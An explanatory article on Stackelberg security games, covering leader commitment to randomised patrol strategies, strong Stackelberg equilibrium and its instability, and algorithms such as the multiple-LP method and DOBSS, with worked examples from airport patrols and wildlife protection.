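# Stackelberg commitment in security games: computing leader-follower strategies for patrols and wildlife protection

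## What is a Stackelberg security game?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a guard force with more places to protect than people to protect them, and an opponent who studies the guards before deciding where to attack. The guard force moves first by committing to a random patrol plan, which gives each possible patrol a fixed probability. The opponent learns those probabilities, but not which patrol will run on a given day, and then attacks the place that suits it best. Solving the game means finding the probabilities that leave the guard force best off once the opponent has responded. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have both used software built on this model, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) report in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*.

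The model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and uses a few of that field's terms.

### Players, payoffs and strategies

A game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, and it need not be money. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) uses the example of a software vendor whose customer may break the licence terms. The vendor can inspect or not, and the customer can comply or cheat. In each cell below, the vendor's payoff comes first.

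| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as "inspect". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as inspecting with probability 10%. When a strategy is mixed, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. If the vendor inspects 1% of the time, the customer's expected payoff from cheating is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, against 0 for complying. If the vendor inspects 20% of the time, the expected payoff from cheating falls to −10. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other's strategy, so the customer's best response is to cheat at the 1% rate and comply at the 20% rate.

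A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, with neither player committing first. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the customer always complied, the vendor would stop inspecting, the customer would then start to cheat, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed. The vendor inspects 10% of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the customer, and the customer cheats 20% of the time, which gives the vendor −2 whether it inspects or not. The customer's payoffs alone determine the vendor's inspection rate. If the penalty were heavier, the vendor would inspect less in equilibrium and the customer would cheat as often as before.

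In a zero-sum game the two payoffs add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker. The inspection game is general-sum, meaning that the payoffs need not add up to zero. When the vendor catches a cheat, for example, both sides lose. The distinction matters because the best mixed strategy to commit to in a two-player zero-sum game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains. In general-sum games the two strategies can differ.

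### From rival firms to random inspections

The idea of a leader and a follower comes from the study of markets. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set it out in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Vienna, 1934), published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In the standard reading of Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of a market with two sellers, both firms choose their output at the same time. Von Stackelberg considered a firm that sets its output first and a rival that then adapts.

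Turocy and von Stengel illustrate the difference with two firms that make memory chips. Each chip earns 12 − *Q* dollars, where *Q* is the firms' total output in millions. If the firms choose their outputs simultaneously, each makes 4 million chips and earns $16 million. If one firm can instead announce an output of 6 million and cannot change it, the rival's best response is to make 3 million, and the leader earns $18 million and the follower $9 million. The leader could then raise its profit to $20 million by cutting its output to 4 million. But a rival who expected that cut would also make 4 million, and both would earn $16 million again. The leader therefore benefits from moving first only because it cannot change its output afterwards.

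Commitment to a mixed strategy came into the theory later. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a field, used it to motivate their treatment of zero-sum games, according to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024). Work on arms control brought it closer to policing. In a game devised by Melvin Dresher, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the visits as they happen. With one visit, two periods and equal stakes on catching and missing a violation, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3, since an early visit leaves the second period free for a violation. In 1966, Michael Maschler added "inspector leadership", in which the inspector announces the random schedule and is bound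 by it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the result to repeated violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, and finds that the inspected party then acts legally for as long as any inspections remain. For finite two-player games in general, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those from Nash equilibria.

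According to Conitzer, any such model requires that the leader's commitment be absolute and that the follower see it before moving. When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A burglar may know that a guard checks the back door on two nights out of five without knowing whether tonight is one of them. If the follower could also see the outcome, randomising would be useless. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that the defender's expected result would then be an average of the results from fixed arrangements, which cannot exceed the best of them.

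### Targets, guards and coverage

In a security game, the leader is a defender and the follower is an attacker who chooses one target to attack from a list. The defender has resources, such as officers, dog teams or checkpoints, but too few to protect every target at once. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is guarded when attacked and one for each if it is not. Korzhyk and colleagues require that protection help the defender and hurt the attacker at every target.

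The condition does not make the game zero-sum, and the security games used in practice are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of the attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) gives another example, in which the attacker mainly wants to damage infrastructure while the defender mainly wants to prevent civilian casualties.

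A schedule is a set of one or more targets that a single resource can protect in one tour. A dog team at Los Angeles airport covers one terminal, so its schedules contain a single target. An air marshal has to get home, so many marshal schedules are pairs of flights, one out and one back. A pure strategy for the defender assigns each resource to a schedule it can carry out, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these assignments.

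From the mixed strategy follows the coverage probability of each target, which is the chance that some resource protects it. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with three targets and two possible assignments, one protecting targets 1 and 2, the other protecting targets 2 and 3. If the defender uses each assignment half the time, the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They are all that either side needs for working out its expected payoff. If the attacker strikes target *t*, which has coverage probability $c_t$, the defender expects

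$$U_d(c,t) = c_t\,U_d^{c}(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^{u}(t),$$

where $U_d^{c}(t)$ and $U_d^{u}(t)$ are the defender's payoffs at *t* with and without protection. The attacker's expected payoff $U_a(c,t)$ has the same form with the attacker's two numbers. Because the formula does not mention individual patrols, it also opens a way to handle games with too many patrols to list.

Very different settings fit this description. *PAWS*, a system for planning foot patrols against poachers (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), divides a conservation area into a grid and treats each cell as a target. An attack is typically placing a snare, and the poacher's reward in a cell depends mostly on how many animals live there.

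### Why patrolling fits the model

Guards are scarce nearly everywhere, so security forces must choose what to leave unguarded. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes how the airport's police cannot cover everything at all times, so adversaries can observe patterns in the patrols and plan around them. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) starts from the same weakness in any predictable allocation of officers, dogs or checkpoints.

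A small invented example shows what predictability costs. An airport has two terminals and one dog team, with these payoffs:

| | Defender, if protected | Defender, if unprotected | Attacker, if protected | Attacker, if unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 4 |
| Terminal 2 | 0 | −5 | −2 | 3 |

Terminal 1 matters more, so a cautious police chief might keep the dogs there permanently. An attacker who notices goes to Terminal 2, and the defender gets −5. Keeping the dogs at Terminal 2 would be worse, at −10. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin each morning, the attacker expects 1.5 at Terminal 1 and 0.5 at Terminal 2, so he chooses Terminal 1 and the defender again expects −5. The defender therefore has to work out how much more often to cover Terminal 1 than Terminal 2.

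The leader and follower are also easier to identify in policing than in commerce. Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not in general settle which of two rival firms would become the leader, whereas a patrol force is out every day, often in uniform, and the attacker can wait and watch. The model's weak point is its assumption about how much the attacker learns. Korzhyk and colleagues note that surveillance costs money, that undercover officers are hard to spot, and that a model with simultaneous choices may describe some attackers better. According to the drone study, an attacker probably could not work out a strategy as complicated as the one the study computes, but it keeps the assumption partly because planning against a stronger attacker may produce a more robust defence.

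### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The standard solution of a security game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, or SSE. Let *X* be the set of the leader's mixed strategies and *Y* the set of the follower's pure strategies, and let $U_L(x,y)$ and $U_F(x,y)$ be the expected payoffs of leader and follower. For each commitment *x*, the follower's best responses form the set

$$BR(x) = \{\,y \in Y : U_F(x,y) \ge U_F(x,y') \text{ for all } y' \in Y\,\}.$$

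An SSE is a commitment $x^*$ together with a best response $y^* \in BR(x^*)$ such that

$$U_L(x^*,y^*) = \max_{x \in X}\; \max_{y \in BR(x)} U_L(x,y).$$

The outer maximum is over the leader's possible commitments. The inner maximum means that when several responses are tied as best for the follower, the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader. In a security game, *x* is the defender's mixed strategy, *y* is the target attacked, and the coverage formulas above give the payoffs.

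In the two-terminal example, the dogs are at Terminal 1 with probability *p*. The attacker expects 4 − 5*p* from striking Terminal 1 and 5*p* − 2 from striking Terminal 2, which are equal when *p* = 0.6. Below 0.6, the attacker strikes Terminal 1 and the defender expects −10(1 − *p*), which is worse than −4. Above 0.6, the attacker strikes Terminal 2 and the defender expects −5*p*, which is worse than −3. At 0.6, both terminals are best responses, so the attacker strikes Terminal 2 under the tie rule and the defender expects −3. In the SSE, the dogs are therefore at Terminal 1 on 60% of days, which is better for the defender than either fixed posting or the fair coin.

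The model assumes that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. This assumption makes little difference, because the defender can usually shift the probabilities slightly and turn the tie into a strict preference. With *p* = 0.61, the attacker strictly prefers Terminal 2, and the defender expects −3.05 instead of −3. The assumption ensures that a best commitment exists. If ties went against the defender, it could get arbitrarily close to −3 but never reach it, which is why the corresponding weak Stackelberg equilibrium can fail to exist.

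To compute the SSE, the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs or have a fair estimate of them. The attacker needs to know only its own payoffs and the coverage probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy and has to infer it from the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice. They suggest that this may be one reason the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

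### Tables and trees

In the games so far, each side chooses once, so the game fits in a table, called the normal form. A game with several moves is easier to write as a tree, called the extensive form, in which each branching point belongs to a player or to chance and each path ends in payoffs. An information set is a group of positions in the tree that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must make the same choice at all of them. For example, an arms inspector who skipped last month's visit does not know whether a violation took place in the meantime. The histories with and without a violation are different positions in the tree but lie in the same information set, so the inspector needs one plan for both.

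## Why can committing first to a random strategy pay?

The chip maker that moved first gained by fixing its output before its rival chose. A leader who can commit to probabilities over actions, not just to a single action, can often gain more. Conitzer illustrates this with the two-by-two game below. The leader picks a row, U or D, the follower picks a column, L or R, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

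| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives her one point more than D in either column. The follower can work this out, so he plays L and gets 1 instead of 0. (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader earns 1.

If she can instead commit to D before he moves, he prefers R and she earns 2. D gives her one point less than the other row in either column, but his switch to R raises her payoff by two.

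The leader can keep the follower playing R without always playing D herself. If she plays U with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so R is a best response as long as *p* is at most 1/2. While he plays R, she expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Her expected payoff therefore rises with *p* until it reaches 2.5 at *p* = 1/2. Above 1/2, he switches to L and she expects only *p*.

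| Probability of U | Follower's payoff from L | Follower's payoff from R | His choice | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | R | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | R | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 2.5 if R, 0.5 if L |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | L | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | L | 1 |

One line of algebra is enough to find the optimum here, and a set of linear programs finds it for larger tables. The follower does not share in the leader's gain. He earns 1 both in the Nash equilibrium and when she commits to D, but only 0.5 when she plays each row half the time.

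### Why an announcement is not enough

Suppose the leader only announces that she will toss a fair coin between U and D. If the follower believes her and plays R, she does best to play U, which earns her 3 instead of 2.5. He expects this and plays L, so she earns 1 again. Announcing D fails for the same reason. Like the chip maker, she gains only if something stops her from going back on her choice.

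Repetition can supply part of that constraint. Suppose a leader plays the same game every day against followers who watch how often she plays each row. She gains half a point a day by secretly switching to U, but once the followers notice and move to L, she gets a point and a half a day less than if she had kept to the coin. Some temptation to switch remains, and it is strongest for a leader who expects the game to end soon or thinks nobody is tracking her choices.

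The result of the coin toss must stay hidden, like the guard's draw for tonight. If the follower saw it, he would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5, less than the 2 she gets from playing D every time.

### The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium

Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee covers every finite two-player game, including Conitzer's. Suppose the leader commits to her mixed strategy from the Nash equilibrium she likes best. The follower's equilibrium strategy was a best response to hers, so every pure strategy he played with positive probability is still a best response. Her Nash payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs against those pure strategies, so at least one of them gives her that much or more. Under the rule that he breaks ties in her favor, he picks a response at least as good for her as that one. Committing therefore gives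 her at least her best Nash payoff, and a different commitment may give her more.

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator randomly draws a pair of strategies and privately tells each player which one to use, and neither gains by disobeying. From each recommendation, the follower can infer how likely the leader is to play each of her strategies. These probabilities form a mixed strategy, and following the recommendation is a best response to it. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average over these recommendations, so she can do at least as well by committing to the mixed strategy that corresponds to the recommendation that is best for her.

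Committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off than choosing simultaneously, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. With simultaneous choices, she breaks even on average. If she has to commit to either side first, the follower shows the other and she loses every time.

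The inspection game between the software vendor and its customer better shows how much a mixed commitment can be worth. In the Nash equilibrium, the vendor inspects 10% of the time and expects −2. If the vendor commits to inspecting 11% of the time, the customer expects −1 from cheating and 0 from complying, so he complies and the vendor expects −0.11. In the Nash equilibrium, the customer has to cheat sometimes, because otherwise the vendor would have no reason to inspect. Once the vendor has committed, it inspects at the chosen rate even if the customer always complies.

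### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game this advantage vanishes, provided the leader can randomise. The follower's best response is always the one that hurts her most, so each commitment gives her the lowest payoff that any response could leave her with. Her best commitment makes that lowest payoff as high as possible, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the result equals her Nash payoff. In matching pennies, if the leader commits to heads 70% of the time, the follower always shows tails and her expected payoff is −0.4. Her best commitment is heads 50% of the time, which gives her 0, as in the simultaneous game.

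Commitment works by steering the follower, which requires some overlap of interests. In Conitzer's game both players prefer DR to DL, so committing to D leads the follower to choose R, as the leader wants. A zero-sum game has no such overlap, because any response that is better for the follower is worse for the leader. How he breaks ties does not matter there either, since responses that are equally good for him are equally bad for her.

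### When the follower is indifferent

In Conitzer's game, the leader's payoff from playing each row half the time depends on how the follower breaks a tie. He earns 0.5 from either column, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he picks R. If he picks L, she gets 0.5 instead of 2.5, less than the 1 she would get without committing.

The usual reply is that the leader can make the same small shift as in the airport example. If she plays U 49% of the time, the follower does better with R by 0.02, and she still expects 2.49. According to *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018), Kiekintveld and colleagues first made this argument explicitly for security games, and later papers have relied on it.

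If the follower breaks ties against her, she can approach 2.5 but never reach it, just as the airport defender could approach −3. This limit is called the pessimistic value. Here it equals the optimistic value, her payoff in the strong equilibrium.

In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir proved that the two values coincide in all generic games. "Generic" here means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce an exception with probability zero. The reason is the same small shift as in the example. For each response the follower might ever make, the leader looks for a commitment that makes that response strictly best for him. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), Gan, Han and colleagues call the margin she can achieve for every response the inducibility gap, Δ. If she mixes a small share ε of such a commitment into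 her optimal one, the response she wants beats all others by at least εΔ, and her loss goes to zero as ε does. In Conitzer's game, D makes R better than L by 1, so a 2% share of D produces the margin of 0.02.

The shift fails when no commitment can make the desired response strictly better. For example, a follower whose payoffs are the same in both columns stays indifferent however the leader changes the probabilities. Guo and colleagues show that patrol schedules can also block the shift, by forcing a defender who uncovers one target to uncover another.

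Risk aversion can block it too. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely states that neither player can foresee. The follower wants to match the leader's row, so he is indifferent only when she plays each row half the time. Whichever row she plays, she gets 1 if he plays left in the first state or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. Either column gives her 0.5 on average, but a risk-averse leader would much rather have him play each column half the time, which gives her an expected 0.5 in both states. He is willing to do that at the exact tie, but the slightest shift in her probabilities makes him choose one column outright, so no nearby commitment comes close to the outcome she wants.

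### Pure and stable, or mixed and unstable

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem concerns the value of the game, the payoff the leader can reach or approach. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, examine what happens if she plays the computed optimum exactly. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's commitment that leaves the leader strictly worse off. The gap is the size of the possible drop in her payoff. In Conitzer's game the equilibrium is unstable and the gap is 2.

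Their main result is that for almost all games the best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable, or mixed and unstable. A weaker version holds when the follower's payoffs are fixed at any values and the leader's payoffs vary freely. The best commitment is then either pure, or mixed and unstable, but a pure one need not be stable.

Conitzer's game illustrates the proof. R is a best response to commitments from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1/2, and L is a best response to those from 1/2 to 1. The leader's payoff is linear in *p* within each range, so it is highest at an endpoint (0, 1/2 or 1). The endpoints 0 and 1 are pure strategies, and at 1/2 the follower is indifferent between L and R. In larger games the ranges become many-sided regions, but a unique best commitment is still at a corner. Any corner that is not a pure strategy borders another region, so the follower is again indifferent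 between two responses. The commitment is unstable because these responses give the leader different average payoffs. If the payoffs vary freely, the two averages are equal with probability zero.

Bulinski and colleagues work through the two-by-two case with the same follower payoffs as in Conitzer's game. The border is stable only if the leader's two payoffs in the left column have the same sum as her two payoffs in the right column. In Conitzer's game the sums are 1 and 5, and half their difference is the gap of 2. If UR gave the leader 1.5 instead of 3, her best commitment would be pure and stable. Mixing U into D would only lower her payoff, so she would commit to D, and the follower would prefer R by 1 point.

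The drop is seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and has a drop of at most *g* is at most *g*/*W* times a constant that depends on the size of the table. This does not make large drops likely, since in many games the best commitment is pure.

"Almost all" has two limits that matter for security. First, zero-sum games are among the exceptions. In matching pennies, for example, the best commitment is mixed and stable. Second, the theorem allows every cell of the leader's table to vary freely, but security games do not. With one guard and ten targets, the table has a hundred cells but only twenty different defender payoffs, two for each target. Such games are a vanishingly small part of all games, so a theorem about almost all games need not hold for them.

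The same instability nevertheless occurs in security games. In the two-terminal airport game, the defender's payoff falls from −3 to −4 if the indifferent attacker strikes Terminal 1 instead. Guo and colleagues regard such ties as a basic feature of security games, because an algorithm that avoids wasting guards on any target usually leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

The usual reply still holds as a claim about value, since the leader in Conitzer's game can get as close to 2.5 as she likes, however the follower breaks ties. But the 2026 result means the computed optimum can't be assumed to be the strategy to play. The optimisation keeps moving probability in the leader's favour until the follower is about to switch, so at a mixed optimum a small change can sharply reduce her payoff. Moving slightly back from that point does not make her safe either. At 49%, a follower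 who overlooks a payoff difference of 0.02 picks L, and she gets 0.49.

Bulinski and colleagues conclude that leaders should be sceptical of optimal commitments that require randomisation. That is good advice about the exact optimum, but it doesn't justify fixed patrols, because the leader can keep randomising with a margin of safety. To make R better for the follower by δ, she plays U with probability (1 − δ)/2 and expects a payoff of 2.5 − δ/2. A margin of 0.1 lowers her expected payoff by 0.05. Even with a margin of 0.5 she expects 2.25, more than the 2 she gets from the best pure commitment.

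Gan and colleagues prove a general version for followers who may choose any response within δ of their best, as attackers who make mistakes may do. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than the inducibility gap Δ, a leader who plans for this error can still guarantee herself at least her strong Stackelberg payoff minus δ/Δ. Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which the exact Stackelberg optimum and the most cautious strategy, which guards against every possible response, both give the leader at least 0.25 less than the best robust commitment. In Conitzer's game, the most cautious strategy is to always play U, which guarantees the leader 1 but loses everything she gained from commitment.

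## How is the best commitment computed when each side moves once?

One line of algebra gave the leader's best probabilities in the two-by-two game. Larger games need a general method, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published one in 2006. A follower who knows the leader's probabilities never needs to randomise, because every action in a best-response mixture is itself a best response. The leader can therefore consider each of the follower's actions in turn and work out the highest payoff she could get while making that action his best response.

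### One linear program for each follower action

Let the leader's actions be the rows *i* of a table and the follower's actions the columns *j*. In each cell, $R_{ij}$ is the leader's payoff and $C_{ij}$ the follower's, and $x_i$ is the probability that the leader plays row *i*. For a fixed column *j*, the leader solves

$$\max_x \sum_i R_{ij}x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i C_{ij}x_i \ge \sum_i C_{ij'}x_i \ \text{ for every column } j', \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1,\quad x_i \ge 0.$$

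This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. The first constraint ensures that the follower cannot do better than *j* by switching to another column. The leader solves one such program for each column and keeps the solution with the highest payoff. Some programs have no solution, because no commitment can induce the follower to choose a column that is always worse for him than another. At least one has a solution, since every commitment has a best response. Because the first constraint allows ties, this method assumes that the follower breaks them in the leader's favour.

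The two-by-two game needs two programs. As before, *p* is the probability of U. The program for L has an optimal value of 1, at *p* = 1, and the program for R has an optimal value of 2.5, at *p* = 1/2, so the leader uses the solution for R.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, use a three-by-three example in which the leader's payoffs are:

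| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The follower earns 1 for matching U with L, M with C or D with R, and 0 otherwise, so he plays the column that matches the most likely row. The leader most wants to play M against L, but he chooses L only if U is at least as likely as M. The program for L therefore splits her probability equally between U and M, which gives her 2. The program for C gives her 2/3, with all three rows equally likely, and the program for R gives her 1, with D played every time. Her best commitment is therefore the equal split between U and M. Letchford and colleagues draw her possible commitments as a triangle, divided into three regions by the follower's best response, and each program searches one region.

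### Why a Nash equilibrium is harder to find

A table with *n* columns needs *n* linear programs, each with one variable per row. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the whole method also runs in polynomial time.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game written as a payoff table. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but seem to have no fast general method for finding it. Finding the best Nash equilibrium, such as the one the leader likes most, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

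The difference comes from the leader's incentives. In a Nash equilibrium her strategy must also be a best response, so the follower may have to mix his actions in exactly the proportions that keep her willing to mix hers, as the customer does in the software inspection game. A direct search for an equilibrium would have to consider every set of columns the follower might mix, and with 50 columns there are more than 10<sup>15</sup> such sets. A committed leader does not have to be willing to play her strategy once the follower has responded, so the follower can settle on a single column, and the commitment method needs 50 programs.

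Letchford and colleagues point out that computing commitments cannot be fundamentally easier than linear programming. Zero-sum games are a special case of the commitment problem, and solving them is equivalent to linear programming.

### Committing to recommendations

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged the separate programs into one. Its variables are the probabilities $p_{ij}$ of the cells of the table:

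$$\max_p \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}p_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i C_{ij}p_{ij} \ge \sum_i C_{ij'}p_{ij} \ \text{ for all } j, j', \qquad \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} = 1,\quad p_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Here the leader draws a cell at random, plays its row and recommends its column to the follower without showing him the row. As in a correlated equilibrium, the follower infers from the recommendation how likely each row is, and the constraint makes following the recommendation his best response. A correlated equilibrium also requires the same constraints for the leader. Conitzer and Korzhyk obtain the commitment problem by dropping the leader's constraints and maximizing her payoff.

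With one follower, recommendations cannot raise the leader's best payoff, because she can always use only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. In the two-by-two game, suppose she recommends L and plays U half the time, and otherwise recommends R and plays each row with equal probability. Her expected payoff is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, for an average of 1.75. If she always recommends R and mixes the rows equally, she gets 2.5. A recommendation that never changes gives the follower no information, so this is the same as an ordinary mixed commitment.

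Conitzer and Korzhyk compared the two approaches on 16 families of games with 50 actions per player. The single program gave the same answers and was generally much faster, though it was slower on random zero-sum games. In preliminary tests it did not scale well to larger tables, which they attributed to its heavier use of memory.

Recommendations can help the leader when there are two or more followers. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come out into the open at A or B. The lion avoids people and can always hide. A photographer wants to be where the lion is, but would rather stay at home than miss it. The manager tosses a coin to choose between A and B, goes there, tells the lion to go to the other place and tells the photographer to stay at home. Both follow the recommendations, because the lion is safe and the photographer would have only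 an even chance of guessing where it is, which is no better than staying at home. The manager therefore gets a payoff of 1 every time.

Without recommendations, the photographer can earn at most 0.5. If she randomises between A and B, the lion hides because it risks meeting her at either place. If she always goes to A, the lion can use B, but no more than half the time, because otherwise she would go there too.

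Recommendations can also matter when a player has private information, a case Xu, Freeman and colleagues study in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. Recommendations can matter in games with several moves too, where the leader can send them as play proceeds.

### When the leader does not know whom she faces

A police force may face both local thieves and terrorists, who value targets differently. A Bayesian Stackelberg game models them as follower types, each with its own payoff table and a known probability of appearing. The leader commits to one mixed strategy before she learns which type she faces. The follower knows his own type and chooses his best response to that strategy.

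*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) gives a small example with one guard and two targets. The defender earns 1 if the attacker strikes the guarded target, 0 if he strikes an unguarded Target 1, and −1 if he strikes an unguarded Target 2. The attacker loses 1 if caught and gains 1 from an unguarded Target 1. He is one of two types, which differ in what they gain from an unguarded Target 2. Type 1, which has probability 84%, gains nothing there, and type 2, which has probability 16%, gains 1.

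Suppose she guards Target 1 with probability *p*. Type 1 attacks Target 1 as long as *p* is at most 2/3, and type 2 does so only up to 1/2. Against type 1 alone her best choice would be 2/3, and against type 2 alone it would be 1/2. She has to choose one value for both, so she needs a program for each combination of responses:

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Values of *p* that lead to this | Defender's best payoff |
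|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 1 | up to 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.507 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | none | none |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | 2/3 and above | −0.33 |

The best commitment is *p* = 2/3, which does well against the common type but loses against the rare one. The choice is close, because if type 2 made up more than a sixth of attackers, the first row would be best and *p* would drop to 1/2.

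With *K* types and *n* actions each, there are $n^K$ combinations. Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011), in *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, give the example of 10 types with 5 actions each, which makes 9,765,625 linear programs. The Harsanyi transformation has the same problem because it rewrites the game as a single table with one column per combination. For a fixed number of types, the work grows polynomially with the number of actions, but it grows exponentially as types are added. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

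Even approximating the best commitment is hard in the worst case. If none of the leader's payoffs is negative, she can always guarantee herself at least 1/*K* of her optimum by planning for one well-chosen type and ignoring the others. Letchford and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially larger share in every game, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

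### DOBSS: one program for all types

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a method that avoids writing out the combinations. The types affect one another only through the leader's strategy *x*, so DOBSS can keep a separate small payoff table for each type. The patrol-planning software at Los Angeles airport later used DOBSS.

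For every type *k* and action *j*, DOBSS has a binary variable $q^k_j$, which is 1 if type *k* chooses action *j* and 0 otherwise. Another variable, $a^k$, stands for the payoff that type *k* gets from his best response. The central constraint is

$$0 \;\le\; a^k - \sum_i C^k_{ij}x_i \;\le\; (1-q^k_j)\,M,$$

where *M* is a large constant. The left-hand inequality makes $a^k$ at least as high as the payoff from every action. If $q^k_j$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so action *j* must pay exactly $a^k$ and is therefore a best response. If $q^k_j$ is 0, the right-hand side is *M*, which is too large to restrict anything. The constant thus switches the constraint on for the chosen action and off for the rest. In the two-by-two game, setting the variable for R to 1 forces *a* to equal 1 − *p*. Since *a* must also be at least *p*, the follower's payoff from L, *p* can be at most 1/2, the same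 condition as before.

The leader's payoff contains products of the form $x_i q^k_j$, which are not linear. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable $z^k_{ij}$ and adds linear constraints that make the two equal. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

For 10 types with 5 actions, DOBSS has 50 binary variables, which can be set in 9,765,625 ways, but the solver rarely has to examine them all. It first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program whose answer is an upper bound on the leader's payoff. Then it fixes the variables step by step. Whenever the upper bound is no better than the payoff of a solution it already has, it discards every combination that includes the choices fixed so far. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of types.

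Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a security robot patrols two houses in a small neighbourhood and a robber picks one house to rob. With two houses and 14 types of robber, DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds, while the multiple-LP method took about 1,000. With four houses, the multiple-LP method could handle only five types within the 30-minute limit, while DOBSS handled all 14 within 400 seconds. DOBSS also outperformed ASAP, an earlier method that restricted how finely the leader could randomise. ASAP took 62% longer on average with five to seven houses, and in about a fifth of the seven-house games it wrongly reported that there was no solution.

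### What has replaced DOBSS

These times come from a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, and there are now faster methods than DOBSS. Jain and colleagues first solve smaller games that contain only some of the types. From these they learn which responses the leader can never induce and the most she could gain from the others. If this rules out two of ten actions for each of five types, the number of response combinations falls from 100,000 to 32,768. In games with six types and 30 actions per player, their method, HBGS, averaged 231 seconds, compared with 12,594 for DOBSS.

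It could also trade a little accuracy for speed. With 50 actions and six types, finding an exact solution took 43,727 seconds. Finding one guaranteed to be within 5 points of the best, where payoffs went up to 100, took 3,131 seconds, and its actual error stayed below 2%. Worst-case hardness is evidently a poor guide to how long random games of this size take to solve.

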